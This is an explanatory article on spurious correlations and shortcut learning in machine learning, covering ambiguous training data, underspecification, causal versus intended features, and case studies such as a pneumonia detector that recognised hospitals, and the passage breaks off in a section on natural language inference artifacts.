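# Spurious correlations as ambiguity in training data

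## What does it mean for training data to be ambiguous?

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, people collect inputs such as photographs, label each one with the answer they want, and train a model until its answers match the labels. Training data are ambiguous when two or more rules match all the labels but disagree about inputs outside the training set. A model can then get a perfect score in training by using a rule that nobody intended. Researchers have studied this problem under many names, including spurious correlation, shortcut learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

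### Stars and moons

A small experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem simply. The researchers made 4,000 pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. They put every star in the top right or bottom left quarter and every moon in the top left or bottom right. Then they trained a fully connected neural network, in which each unit has a separate weight for every pixel or every unit in the previous layer, to tell the two shapes apart. After five passes through the pictures, it labelled all of them correctly, and it also did well on new pictures with the same layout. The researchers then tested it on 2,000 pictures in which the shapes could appear anywhere, and it got 51.0% right, about the same as guessing.

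The network had learned location instead of shape. Consistently applying a location rule gives a score near the network's 51.0%, which is also about what guessing would give. A star placed at random lands in one of the quarters where stars appeared in training about half the time, and the rule classifies those stars correctly and the rest incorrectly.

A feature is a property of the input that a model could use to predict the label, and these pictures have at least two, shape and location. A decision rule turns features into an answer. Shape is the intended feature, the one the task's designers want the model to use. The link between location and label is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but might not hold where the model is used. A rule that relies on such a correlation is a shortcut. It does well on data like the training data and fails when the correlation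 no longer holds. A same-distribution test uses new pictures in the old layout (many papers write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). A shifted test ("o.o.d.", out of distribution) uses the pictures with random positions. A moon in a star quarter is a conflict example, since its shape indicates one label and its location the other, so the model's answer shows which feature it used.

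Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the same pictures, and it scored 100% on both the training pictures and the shifted test. A convolutional network applies the same small patches of weights across the whole image. This one then averaged the responses over the whole canvas, which removed most of the information about position. For the fully connected network, location is about as simple as a rule can be. The network can add up the bright pixels in the two star quarters and subtract those in the two moon quarters, and the sign of the result gives the label. Recognising an outline wherever it appears requires a more complicated rule.

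The two networks differ in their inductive bias, which is everything about a learner, apart from its training data, that makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit. Inductive bias usually favours some rules without making the others impossible to learn. Geirhos and colleagues write that convolution makes location harder to use, which is accurate, but their footnote saying that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from taking the location shortcut is too strong. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, put an identical patch in the top left or the bottom right of an image and found that a convolutional network with one layer and a single filter could tell the two positions apart perfectly. The filter's response to a patch near one border falls outside the image and disappears, while near the opposite border it survives, and that difference encodes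 position. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the effect reached 128 pixels in from the border, which is past the centre of an ordinary 224-pixel input.

### Four nested sets of rules

To define a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which every picture does. The second set contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit. For example, a stored list of the 4,000 training pictures and their labels would score 100% in training but could not label a new picture. The third set contains the rules that also pass a test on data from the same distribution. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which still works when the data shift.

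Three rules for the star-and-moon pictures are in the third set: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels. Counting white pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Random positions | Random sizes, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
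| Stored list of training pictures | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The first two columns of results cannot separate the last three rules, however many pictures go into them. The last two columns can, but only together. The convolutional network's perfect score on randomly placed figures rules out location, but it does not rule out pixel count. A network that averages its responses over the whole canvas is well placed to measure how much white there is. So the experiment shows that the first network took a shortcut, but it does not quite show that the second one learned shape. In the journal version of the paper, Geirhos and colleagues say the intended rule passes "all relevant" shifted tests, so somebody has to decide which shifts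 are relevant.

That decision comes from outside the data. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on the observer, although people often have firm expectations. Under the definition in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), someone first marks certain input features as relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set is spurious. The survey's example is a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to classify the same photographs by habitat, the background becomes relevant and the birds' appearance becomes spurious.

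A training set consists of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is its label. The set is ambiguous between two rules f and g if f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some other input x that the model may receive. The inputs on which f and g differ are called conflict examples, and a strictly ambiguous training set contains none.

Many real datasets contain a few examples that break the correlation, and definitions of "spurious correlation" differ on whether such examples are required. The definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the same spurious attribute to occur with more than one label, as when a handful of waterbirds stand on land. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious, as in the stars and moons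 example, where no training star sits in a moon quarter. The difference affects how to interpret a model's failure. When the correlation is perfect, nothing in the training data could have corrected a model that uses location. When one example in twenty goes against the background, a rule based on the bird fits the data better, and a model that still relies on the background fails to use that evidence. The literature calls both cases spurious correlations. Ye and colleagues reserve the word "underspecified" for data that several plausible hypotheses describe equally well, and they associate it with small datasets.

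### What the data contribute and what the learner contributes

According to Geirhos and colleagues, the first of two things a shortcut needs is an opportunity in the data. Cows usually graze on grass, so most photographs of cows also show grass, and detecting grass works as a way to detect cows. Image classifiers that learned this shortcut failed to recognize cows on a beach, and one network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

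The second is a learner that fails to combine features. A standard classifier learns discriminatively, which means that training rewards it for telling the dataset's categories apart, using any feature that works. The model doesn't have to represent how a cow's legs, outline and hide go together. If one feature separates the classes, the model can ignore the rest, and Geirhos and colleagues cite cases in which a decision depended on a single pixel. They also cite networks that rely on an object's texture and largely disregard its shape, so that they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A good object recogniser should ignore where the object is in the frame, but ignoring a feature becomes a problem when people count that feature as part of the category's definition.

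The location rule depended on both the training data and the network, and changing either could remove it. If the researchers had scattered the stars and moons over the whole canvas during training, location would have predicted nothing, so no network could have benefited from using it. Instead, they kept the pictures the same and changed the network, which also removed the location rule. The data create the ambiguity and the learner resolves it in one direction, so the two need different explanations and remedies.

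Geirhos and colleagues count the training data as one of four components of inductive bias, along with the architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The more usual definition separates the data from inductive bias, which lets us ask how a given learner handles a given ambiguity.

When several features predict the label equally well, a network's choice among them is fairly regular. *Shortcuts*, a general-audience essay in The Gradient that shares three authors with the 2020 paper, says that since location and shape are both valid solutions, there is no reason to expect a network to prefer one of them. This is right about the data but hard to accept about networks, because even in their own experiment with stars and moons, changing the architecture changed the outcome. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs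 Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images in which colour, shape and scale predicted the label equally well, and found an order of preference that was largely the same across architectures. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, for one simple two-layer network, the simpler, spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as it can be. The 2020 paper ends by asserting that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution. That is close to circular unless ease can be measured separately from what the network learns, and the stars and moons experiment already suggests that ease depends on the network as much as on the feature.

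### Rats, a horse and the blocking effect

Animals can learn this way too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters eventually discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. Each colour had its own odour, so either cue would have led the rats through the maze. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent colour vision disappeared. As with the stars and moons, the shifted test separated the two cues. The story is an anecdote from a personal communication by Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, reconfirmed by email in 2019. The Gradient places the laboratory at the University of Oxford.

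The horse Clever Hans is the older and more famous case, and gave the field one of its names. Hans seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that careful examination showed he relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

A third parallel is the blocking effect. Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014), in *Selectivity in associative learning*, describe the psychologist Leon Kamin's original procedure. Rats repeatedly heard a white noise followed by a shock. Then they received the noise together with a light, followed by the same shock. The light now predicted the shock as reliably as the noise did, yet the rats learned little about the light. Geirhos and colleagues liken this to a network that finds one predictive feature and disregards the others.

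The comparison with blocking is loose, because in blocking one cue is learned before the other is introduced. In the stars and moons example, shape and location appeared together from the first picture. This is closer to overshadowing, in which two new cues appear together and the more noticeable one ends up with most of the control over behaviour. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) illustrates overshadowing with a squirrel that could find fallen fruit by a tree's shape or by its smell. The squirrel comes to follow the smell, and in the odourless season it fails to recognise the tree as a source of food.

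One equation, the Rescorla–Wagner model, covers both effects. After each pairing of cues with an outcome, the strength V of a cue X changes by

ΔV_X = α_X · β · (λ − ΣV)

where α_X is the salience of the cue (how readily it captures attention), β is a rate that depends on the outcome, λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The bracket is the prediction error, and the cues share it. Suppose smell has a salience of 0.4 and shape 0.1, with β set to 1. The first pairing gives them strengths of 0.4 and 0.1. The error has now halved, so the second adds 0.2 and 0.05. The total approaches 1, at which point learning stops, with smell at 0.8 and shape stuck at 0.2, although each predicted the fruit equally well throughout. In blocking, the noise is already near 1 when the light first appears, the error is near zero, and the light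 gains almost nothing.

Something similar can happen in a network, which also learns by reducing error. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

The animal evidence for the comparison is less certain than textbooks suggest. Sosa and Treviño report that one group of researchers failed 15 times to reproduce blocking in mice and several strains of rat. A critic replied that many of those failures had ordinary explanations, such as the two cues differing in salience, since rodents tend to find tones more salient than lights. Overshadowing is better established, but in some studies the weaker cue regained its effect after the experimenters extinguished the response to the stronger one. Those animals had apparently learned about both cues but acted on only one, which the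 equation does not predict. The parallels show that very different learners face the same ambiguity, but they are weak evidence that the learners resolve it by the same mechanism.

### Do larger datasets remove the opportunities?

A larger image collection may include more unusual scenes, such as cows on beaches, and still contain coincidences that a model can use as shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in their preprint that shortcut opportunities are "by no means disappearing" as datasets grow by orders of magnitude. In the journal version, they make the milder claim that large real-world datasets usually still contain many such opportunities.

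Later work on dataset bias supports at least the milder claim. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three huge, varied collections of web images a picture came from. With a million training images from each collection, it correctly classified 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. When they instead drew all three sets at random from a single collection, the task became intractable, as expected when the sets have no systematic differences. Liu and He concluded that networks learn generalisable patterns specific to each collection, and they saw signs that some of these patterns concern the pictures' content.

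Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced most of the effect to a more trivial cause, image resolution. The three collections differ in typical resolution, and shrinking every image to the same size leaves faint traces of the original resolution. Networks trained only on the distortions left by resizing scored 88 to 89%, higher than the same networks scored on the pictures themselves. When the networks were given 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures at a resolution typical of one collection, they assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection. Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the real images by content, without using the collections' names, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

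This finding weakens the idea that the big collections differ greatly in subject matter, but it makes the shortcut problem look worse, because a cue unrelated to what the images depict persisted across hundreds of millions of them. Such a cue is harmless unless it correlates with the label a model has to learn. If most pictures of one category come from one source, for example, the model can use the cue as a shortcut. Liu and He had also found that accuracy rose with the number of training images, which they took as a sign of real learning rather than memorising. Saleknia and Sabokrou instead attribute the rise to the network learning each collection's resolutions more exactly, and so making better use of the superficial cue.

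## Why can more data of the same kind not show which feature is right?

If two features occur together in every example, more data of the same kind only helps a learner estimate more accurately how often each pairing occurs. It doesn't show which feature people had in mind when they labeled the examples.

### The diagonal dataset

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* puts this situation in an exact form. Take images that vary in colour and shape, with L possible colours and L possible shapes, and write X_ij for an image with colour i and shape j. Arranged in a grid, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape, the images fill L² cells. If the label of X_ij is i, the task is to classify colour. If the label is j, the task is to classify shape. Both tasks use the same images, and only the labels differ. The diagonal dataset keeps just the cells in which the two numbers agree:

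D_diag = {(X_ii, label i) : i = 1, …, L}

With L = 3, for example, it might contain red triangles labelled 1, green squares labelled 2 and blue ellipses labelled 3, but no green triangles.

A solution set contains every setting of a network's weights that gives zero error on some dataset. Write Θ_diag for the solution set of the diagonal dataset, Θ_colour for that of the full grid labelled by colour, and Θ_shape for that of the full grid labelled by shape. Then

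Θ_colour ⊂ Θ_diag, Θ_shape ⊂ Θ_diag, and Θ_colour ∩ Θ_shape = ∅.

The error on a dataset is the average of the errors in its cells. No cell's error can be negative, so the average is zero only if every cell's error is zero. A network that labels the whole grid correctly by colour therefore also labels the diagonal correctly, because the diagonal is part of that grid and has the same labels. The same is true of a network that labels the whole grid correctly by shape. But no network can follow both rules over the whole grid, because it would have to answer both 2 and 1 for a green triangle.

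Many other rules also fit. With L = 3, the diagonal fixes the answer in three of the nine cells and leaves six open. Each open cell can take any of three labels, so 3⁶ = 729 rules based on colour and shape have zero error. These include the colour rule and the shape rule. The rest are mixtures, such as following colour except when the picture shows a blue triangle.

Suppose the training set grows from a thousand diagonal images to a million. The colour rule and the shape rule both label every new image correctly, so the added images can't show which rule is right. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Both rules give each observed label a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 for every image and 1ⁿ = 1 for n images, and the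 odds stay the same. If a network trained on such data prefers one feature, the preference comes from its inductive bias. In the paper's experiments with simple shapes, the preferred feature was usually colour.

More diagonal data can reveal that a pattern in a small sample was a coincidence, but they cannot eliminate a rule that gives the right answer for every example the collection procedure can produce.

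Testing on data from the same distribution fails for the same reason. To find out which feature a network uses, though not which one people intended, the paper measures "unbiased accuracy". It tests the network equally often on every combination of colour and shape, and scores the answers separately against the colour labels and the shape labels. With L colours and L shapes, a network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% by colour and 1/L by shape, because the two sets of labels agree in only L of the L² combinations. With three colours and three shapes, the scores are 100% and 33.3%.

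*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), concludes that nobody can solve this problem from diagonal data without knowing the task the model will face, because an adversary who chooses the task after training can always pick a feature the model did not use. Annotating each picture with its colour doesn't help, since on the diagonal the colour annotation is identical to the label. The textbook criticises conference papers for often claiming success anyway, usually because they have used extra information without acknowledging it.

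### Counting errors on cows and camels

A training set might contain 1,000 pictures of cows on grass and 1,000 of camels on sand. One rule classifies each picture by the animal, and another by the background. The table shows how many errors each rule makes on these pictures, and how many it makes after 1% of the animals, ten cows and ten camels, are moved to the other background.

| Training pictures | Errors of the animal rule | Errors of the background rule |
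|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cows on grass, 1,000 camels on sand | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times as many of each | 0 | 0 |
| 990 cows on grass, 10 on sand; 990 camels on sand, 10 on grass | 0 | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| Ten times as many of each | 0 | 200 of 20,000 (1%) |

Twenty conflict examples can show which feature is right, which 18,000 additional ordinary pictures could not do. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) states that a model can tell spurious features from stable ones only if the training set contains samples that break the correlation.

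The twenty exceptions are overwhelming statistical evidence for the animal rule. Even if the background rule is allowed a 1% error rate, it gives the 2,000 observed labels a combined probability of 0.99¹⁹⁸⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹, while the animal rule gives them a probability of 1. But training reduces average loss, and the two rules differ little on that measure. A model that always answers "cow" is wrong half the time. Switching to the background rule cuts the error rate from 50% to 1%, and only removing the last 1% depends on using the animal. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so it leaves somewhat more to gain. It falls from 0.693 for a model that guesses to 0.056 for one that predicts from the background with 99% confidence, which leaves about 8% of the original loss. Adding pictures in the same proportions strengthens the statistical evidence but does not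 change the gap in average loss.

A model can also get a perfect training score by relying on the background and memorising the 20 exceptions. It would then get about 1% of new pictures wrong. A test on pictures from the same distribution could reveal this in principle, but 200 pictures would include only about two exceptions, and two errors are easy to put down to chance.

As with the bird photographs, the information comes from how somebody labelled cases on which the rules disagree. If the same 20 pictures had been labelled "pasture" and "desert", they would have counted against the animal rule.

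### Equal test scores, different models

Nobody can list all the rules that fit a large collection of photographs, but researchers can train the same model many times and check whether the copies behave alike. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues did this with several kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform about equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. The term covers more than ambiguity in a dataset, because a pipeline also includes the architecture and the training procedure.

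One example from D'Amour and colleagues uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Suppose the observed rate is 0.2 per day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the model's equations imply that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. More reports from the early weeks would make the estimate of the growth rate more precise, but they would not show which forecast is right. As D'Amour and colleagues note, epidemiologists use other kinds of evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, which provide direct information about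 D.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, roughly 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

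The copies also disagreed on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. On average, two copies gave different answers to 16.0% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because the copies were only about 26% accurate on ObjectNet, and networks that are often wrong have more ways to differ. Their overall accuracy on ObjectNet varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, but that was still more than random differences in their errors would explain.

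These results show that the copies differ, but not which features are responsible. A case study with the language model BERT comes closer to identifying them. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT on the same text, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, again changing only the seeds. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then gave them sentences with two candidates for the pronoun, a person named by profession and somebody else. The wording showed which one was meant, but a model could instead rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

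For each profession, the researchers measured how much the model's answer changed with the pronoun's gender and compared this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models. Earlier work had found a similar spread, 0.31 to 0.55, among models of different types. Accuracy on the ordinary test was almost unrelated to reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.08. So the training task did not require a strong gender shortcut, and choosing the model with the best test score would not have avoided one.

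The survey by Ye and colleagues associates underspecification with small datasets, but the version of ImageNet that researchers usually train on has about 1.28 million pictures. Agreement between copies of a network does not show that the data are unambiguous. On the diagonal dataset, networks started from different random weights mostly learned the same feature, although the data did not favor it. Changing the seed reveals ambiguity only when the inductive bias is weak enough for chance to affect the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their method as conservative, because it underestimates the problem.

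### Causal features and intended features

A natural proposal is that the right feature is the one that causes the label. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) gives an example where this works well. An image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar or both, and the two kinds of bar correlate equally strongly with some outcome. Adding or erasing the horizontal bar changes the probability of the outcome, but adding or erasing the vertical bar does not, because the vertical bar is linked to the outcome only through a hidden common cause. Editing the images would reveal this difference, which comparing the two correlations would miss.

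Most machine learning systems, though, infer causes from their effects, as Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf point out in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018). When a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray, for example, the label records the disease, and the disease causes a shadow on the image. A doctor would want the model to use that shadow, but it would be excluded if only causes of the label counted as right features.

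The direction of causation can depend on what the label records. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a robust cue as one that causes the label, such as the body of a car in a picture labelled "car". This is correct if the label records what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture. But if it records what was in front of the camera, the car caused the pixels. The picture and the word are the same in both cases, so no number of such pairs can show which description is true.

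A feature can also cause the label and still be unwanted. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful, so enthusiasm does influence the votes. There may also be a link that is not causal. If books get warmer reviews than other products, and book buyers click "helpful" more readily, positive reviews will tend to have more votes for that reason too. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether either link is spurious for a particular use. A complete causal diagram would explain where the correlation comes from but would not settle whether the model should use it.

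The diagram still matters, because the appropriate remedy depends on it. Let Y be the label, Z an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and f(X) the model's prediction from the text X. Veitch and colleagues want f(X) to stay the same when Z changes and everything else is held fixed. Since nobody observes the same review written with a different Z, they derive weaker conditions that can be checked in ordinary data:

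- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, f(X) must be independent of Z among examples with the same Y.
- If the text causes the label, and Y and Z are associated only through a common cause, f(X) must be independent of Z across all examples.

These conditions generally conflict. If Y and Z are correlated, a model that predicts every label correctly satisfies the first condition, because its prediction never varies among examples with the same label, but violates the second, because its predictions are as correlated with Z as the labels are. An analyst therefore has to know how the data arose before choosing which condition to enforce, yet the same table of texts, labels and attributes may be compatible with both accounts of its origin.

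### Underdetermination and "grue"

Philosophers of science call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might make children aggressive, aggressive children might seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, might cause both. The entry also distinguishes choices between theories that current evidence cannot settle from those that even all possible evidence could not. The choice between colour and shape on the diagonal is only temporarily underdetermined, since a single labelled green triangle would settle it.

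More data of the same kind would still leave rival rules, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, these observations equally support the generalisations that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue, but the first predicts that the next emerald examined after t will be green and the second that it will be blue.

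A grue-like rule for photographs would classify pictures taken before the model's release by the animal and later ones by the background. A training picture of a cow on sand is no evidence against this rule, because every training picture predates the release. However varied the training data is, some alternative rule always fits it, and only a learner's inductive bias can exclude that rule. In practice, few people worry about rules of this sort. The background rule is a more serious problem because it is simple and natural, and networks do learn it.

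Goodman's own solution was that people rightly prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that it has been used in many more past predictions. He argued that "grue" can't be rejected for having a more complicated definition, because a language could take "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) as its basic words, and in that language the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions t.

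Entrenchment does not settle the case of cows on grass, because "cow" and "grass" are both thoroughly familiar. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither has the better entrenched vocabulary, Goodman calls them nonprojectible, meaning that the evidence does not justify extending either to new cases. But a standard classifier given a picture of a cow on a beach still has to output a label.

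### Is the background legitimate evidence?

A reasonable objection is that using the background is fine, because cows do stand on grass more often than camels do and people also use context to recognise things. Mucsányi and colleagues accept this for data that keep coming from the same distribution. If several features are perfectly aligned with the label and stay that way, a model can use any of them.

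When the picture is unclear, ignoring the background would even be a mistake. Take the collection above, in which 99% of cows stand on grass and 99% of camels on sand, with equal numbers of each animal. Suppose a blurred outline favours a camel by three to one, but the animal is standing on grass. Grass is 99 times as common with cows as with camels. If blur is equally likely to affect any picture, the combined odds are 99 to 3, or 33 to 1, in favour of a cow, and a model that gives these odds is making the best use of the evidence.

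If the model is then used at a zoo where either animal may stand on either surface, the grass no longer helps identify the animal, and the correct odds are three to one in favour of a camel. The model will still predict "cow" with 97% confidence. Its inference was sound for the old pictures, but it depends on proportions that don't hold at the zoo. Calling its use of the background an error is therefore a claim about where people will use the model.

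Mucsányi and colleagues include that claim in their definition of a spurious correlation, so the link between cows and grass could be spurious for the zoo but reliable for a rancher. Veitch and colleagues assume, more specifically, that causal relations stay fixed and that only the associations produced by common causes or by the selection of data can change, as when books are rare among the training reviews but common among later ones.

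Deploying a model sometimes breaks the correlation. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so the most accurate model on the original data would have to use the ink. More data of the same kind would only confirm that the ink is useful. But a model meant to help doctors reach a diagnosis will be given photographs taken before anyone has marked the lesion.

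D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and contrast it with underspecification, in which a model that avoids the shortcut can score just as well. In their study of models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, the models relied to varying degrees on the time of day and on which tests staff had ordered. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the timestamps performed as well as one trained with them on test data from the same distribution. The objection is therefore weak for the timestamps but strong for the ink, which adds information that the image lacks.

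People can also rule out a feature for reasons unrelated to its reliability. A borrower's ethnicity might keep predicting loan defaults wherever a lender uses the model, but using it could still be unfair or illegal. Testing the model on the lender's future customers would not expose this shortcut, because the correlation would still hold.

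## How do misleading features get into real datasets, and how are they found?

A feature can become correlated with a label because of how the world is, how people collected the inputs, how they wrote or labelled the examples, or which examples they kept. Cows often stand on grass, so photographs of cows often show grass, no matter who takes them. Similarly, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays may learn to detect the tube. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that such a model could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where new patients do not have tubes yet.

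Data collection adds correlations unrelated to the subject. Hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, so the traces a scanner leaves on an image can indicate a diagnosis. The study protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* identifies this as an important risk for a system that grades prostate biopsies, because the patient groups differ in cancer severity and had their samples digitised on different scanners.

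Annotation also introduces misleading features. When crowd workers have to write a sentence that contradicts another, they often use a word such as "no" or "never", so these words predict the contradiction label.

The way examples are selected can create a correlation even if every example is accurate. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) imagine in *Spawrious* that researchers photograph two groups of animals in summer, when one group lives in eastern Russia and the other in the west. The groups trade places in winter, and a model that learned to tell them apart by the summer landscapes will confuse them. Ye and colleagues note that chance can have the same effect in small samples.

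### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels, which came from radiologists' written reports, marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

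Several coincidences contributed to this gap. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software was also looser, counting an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The researchers trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. They measured its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

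A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scored 0.861 on the pooled test. Based on the disease rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in that test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule therefore orders them correctly with probability 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

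Knowing which hospital a patient attended does not help rank patients within that hospital. When Zech and colleagues tested the pooled model on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for models trained only on that hospital's data. Pooling the data had barely changed how well the network ranked patients within each hospital, so the high combined score probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

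A second network, trained to name the hospital, correctly identified it for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The survey by Ye and colleagues mentions pneumonia networks that rely on such tokens "instead of learning the pathological features of the disease". This description is too strong for the network of Zech and colleagues, which still ranked patients within a hospital much better than chance. The hospital could also be recognised without the token. In a sample of NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each sufficient on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

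To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. They varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals but kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
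| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at the training hospitals, whichever one had more pneumonia. The evidence that the shortcut also made the network worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst Indiana scores (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

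### Word overlap in sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, compared with 34 to 35% for always choosing the most common label, even though the task should be close to impossible without the premise.

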